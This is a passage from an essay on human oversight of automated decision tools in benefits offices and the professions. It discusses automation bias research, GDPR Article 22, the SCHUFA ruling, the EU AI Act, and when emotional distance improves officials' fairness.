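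The legal philosopher Sylvie Delacroix thinks the tools themselves could help restore ethical attention. In *Computer Systems Fit for the Legal Profession?* (2018), she argues that professionals' ethical lapses most often come from failing to notice something only distantly connected to the problem they are working on. A lawyer who advises on a merger may not think about the people who live near the factory, or may overlook a vulnerable member of her client's family. Routine makes this worse. Delacroix quotes G. K. Chesterton's remark that legal officials no longer see the prisoner in the dock, only "the usual man in the usual place".

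She proposes "ethics aware" systems that broaden what the professional considers. They would draw on research into creativity, especially how people come up with many ideas and switch between different kinds. A system could raise a point from outside the immediate question or describe the case from someone else's position, instead of recommending an answer. In the benefits office, it might prompt the professional to think about who else depends on the payment, or what could innocently explain the missing payslip.

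Delacroix also wants professionals to keep teaching the system. In interactive machine learning, users regularly give a model feedback and watch how it changes. Officers could meet each month to discuss cases in which they disagreed with the tool and decide what it should take into account. She fears that people who trust a machine to get their "moral sums" right will stop examining their values, which would then stay fixed. Difficult moral judgments are uncomfortable, so any chance to "pass the moral buck" to a system is attractive.

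Professionals could come to rely on an ethics-aware tool to notice ethical problems for them. If the screen usually warns an officer about hardship, she may assume that a file without a warning involves none. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored a simulated flight. Half had a computer that announced most events but failed to announce six that it should have. Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The students with the computer still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84.

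An ethical prompt could similarly help people notice the problems its designers foresaw but make them worse at noticing others. Prompts that ask open questions may carry less of this risk than alerts, because a question doesn't imply that the tool has already checked. Delacroix doesn't test her proposal, but she cites a study that could serve as a model. Researchers used virtual reality to see whether family doctors noticed signs that a child might be at risk during a consultation about something else. A similar test could compare what lawyers or benefits officers notice with and without the prompts.

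### What the law requires

Laws on automated decisions mostly regulate whether a person takes part, rather than what that person has to notice. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions, for example when a law authorises the decision and includes safeguards. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that token human involvement doesn't take a decision outside the article, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

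In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended the article's reach in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank decided. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bank could say a person was involved, SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing, and the applicant would lose her protection. A company that supplies risk scores to a benefits office could face the same argument if officers nearly always follow them.

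Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, staying aware of automation bias and being able to override or stop them. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Tools that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits count as high-risk.

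These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefits and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, a European benefits officer depends mainly on the GDPR and national law.

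California is more specific about health insurance. Since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny care there as medically unnecessary. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A doctor who signed 50 such denials in ten seconds would struggle to show that she had considered all this. In September 2026, the state also adopted a law against firing workers based on AI alone. The value of such a ban depends on how much a manager must do before the decision counts as hers.

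### Whether oversight rules help

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiment with Yiling Chen, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm. He says people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. They defer to wrong outputs, override right ones and may change their priorities without realising it. The policies also make a faulty tool look acceptable, because officials can say that a person checks every decision. If something goes wrong, the public may blame that person, who had little power over the tool.

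Staying attentive is still difficult with a more accurate tool. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI system rarely makes mistakes, and so miss the few it does make. An officer who handles 40 files a day would meet about two errors a day if 50 of every 1,000 recommendations were wrong, but only about one every five weeks if one in 1,000 were wrong, and she may have stopped looking by then.

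Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to approve the algorithm. He doesn't conclude that governments should let the tools decide alone. For the benefits office, testing the oversight would mean planting known errors in a trial and counting how many the officers catch. If they caught hardly any, the office couldn't use their review to defend the tool.

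Defenders of oversight can reply that people sometimes catch errors, as child protection workers in Allegheny County did when a faulty score was too low. The Allegheny case is a reason to give other reviewers similar working conditions, which Green's demand for evidence would also encourage.

A human reviewer may also have value apart from accuracy. A family can explain its circumstances to her, and she can be required to give an answer that someone else can challenge. Removing the oversight rule might leave the tool in place without that protection. These replies are convincing only if the family can reach her and she has the power to change the result. An officer who has ten seconds and doesn't know the cut-off provides neither benefit, and her name on the decision could make it harder for the family to find out who was responsible.

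### When distance helps

Some distance protects the people affected from favouritism and dislike, so the rewritten screen mentions the family's rent but shows no name or photograph. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* recommends a related method, sequential unmasking, in which experts receive information in a planned order so that potentially biasing details don't influence how they read the evidence.

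Distance also helps officers treat similar families alike. If one mother explains her situation movingly on the phone and another, equally poor, doesn't answer, an officer who decides by how strongly she feels will keep paying the first and suspend payments to the second. In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues found that people who imagined the feelings of a seriously ill child were more willing to move her up a waiting list, ahead of children who needed help more.

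More moral engagement is therefore likely to make decisions worse when the officer feels it toward only some of the people affected, or when her feelings depend on things that shouldn't matter. It can also make them worse when she lacks the facts. An officer who is certain that a claimant is cheating honest taxpayers may be highly engaged and still be wrong about the payslip. Strong feelings about fairness could also make her harsher than the score recommends.

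An official can test a consideration by asking whether she would apply it to every file. "The family will miss its rent" passes because the office can ask about rent in every case, while "She sounded like my sister" fails. The office could show the first kind of fact on the screen and leave out details that mainly invite favouritism, although disability, language or family ties can be irrelevant in one case and essential in another.

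Officers also need some protection from distress. The drone pilots who watched their targets' families understood what they were doing, and some suffered for it. An officer who pictured the distress of 60 families a day might burn out, start avoiding the hardest files or become numb to all of them. She needs enough composure to read the second page of a file, just as a doctor giving bad news needs enough to explain the treatment. But if she is upset because the rules force her to harm people, making the families less visible would relieve her distress without changing the rules.
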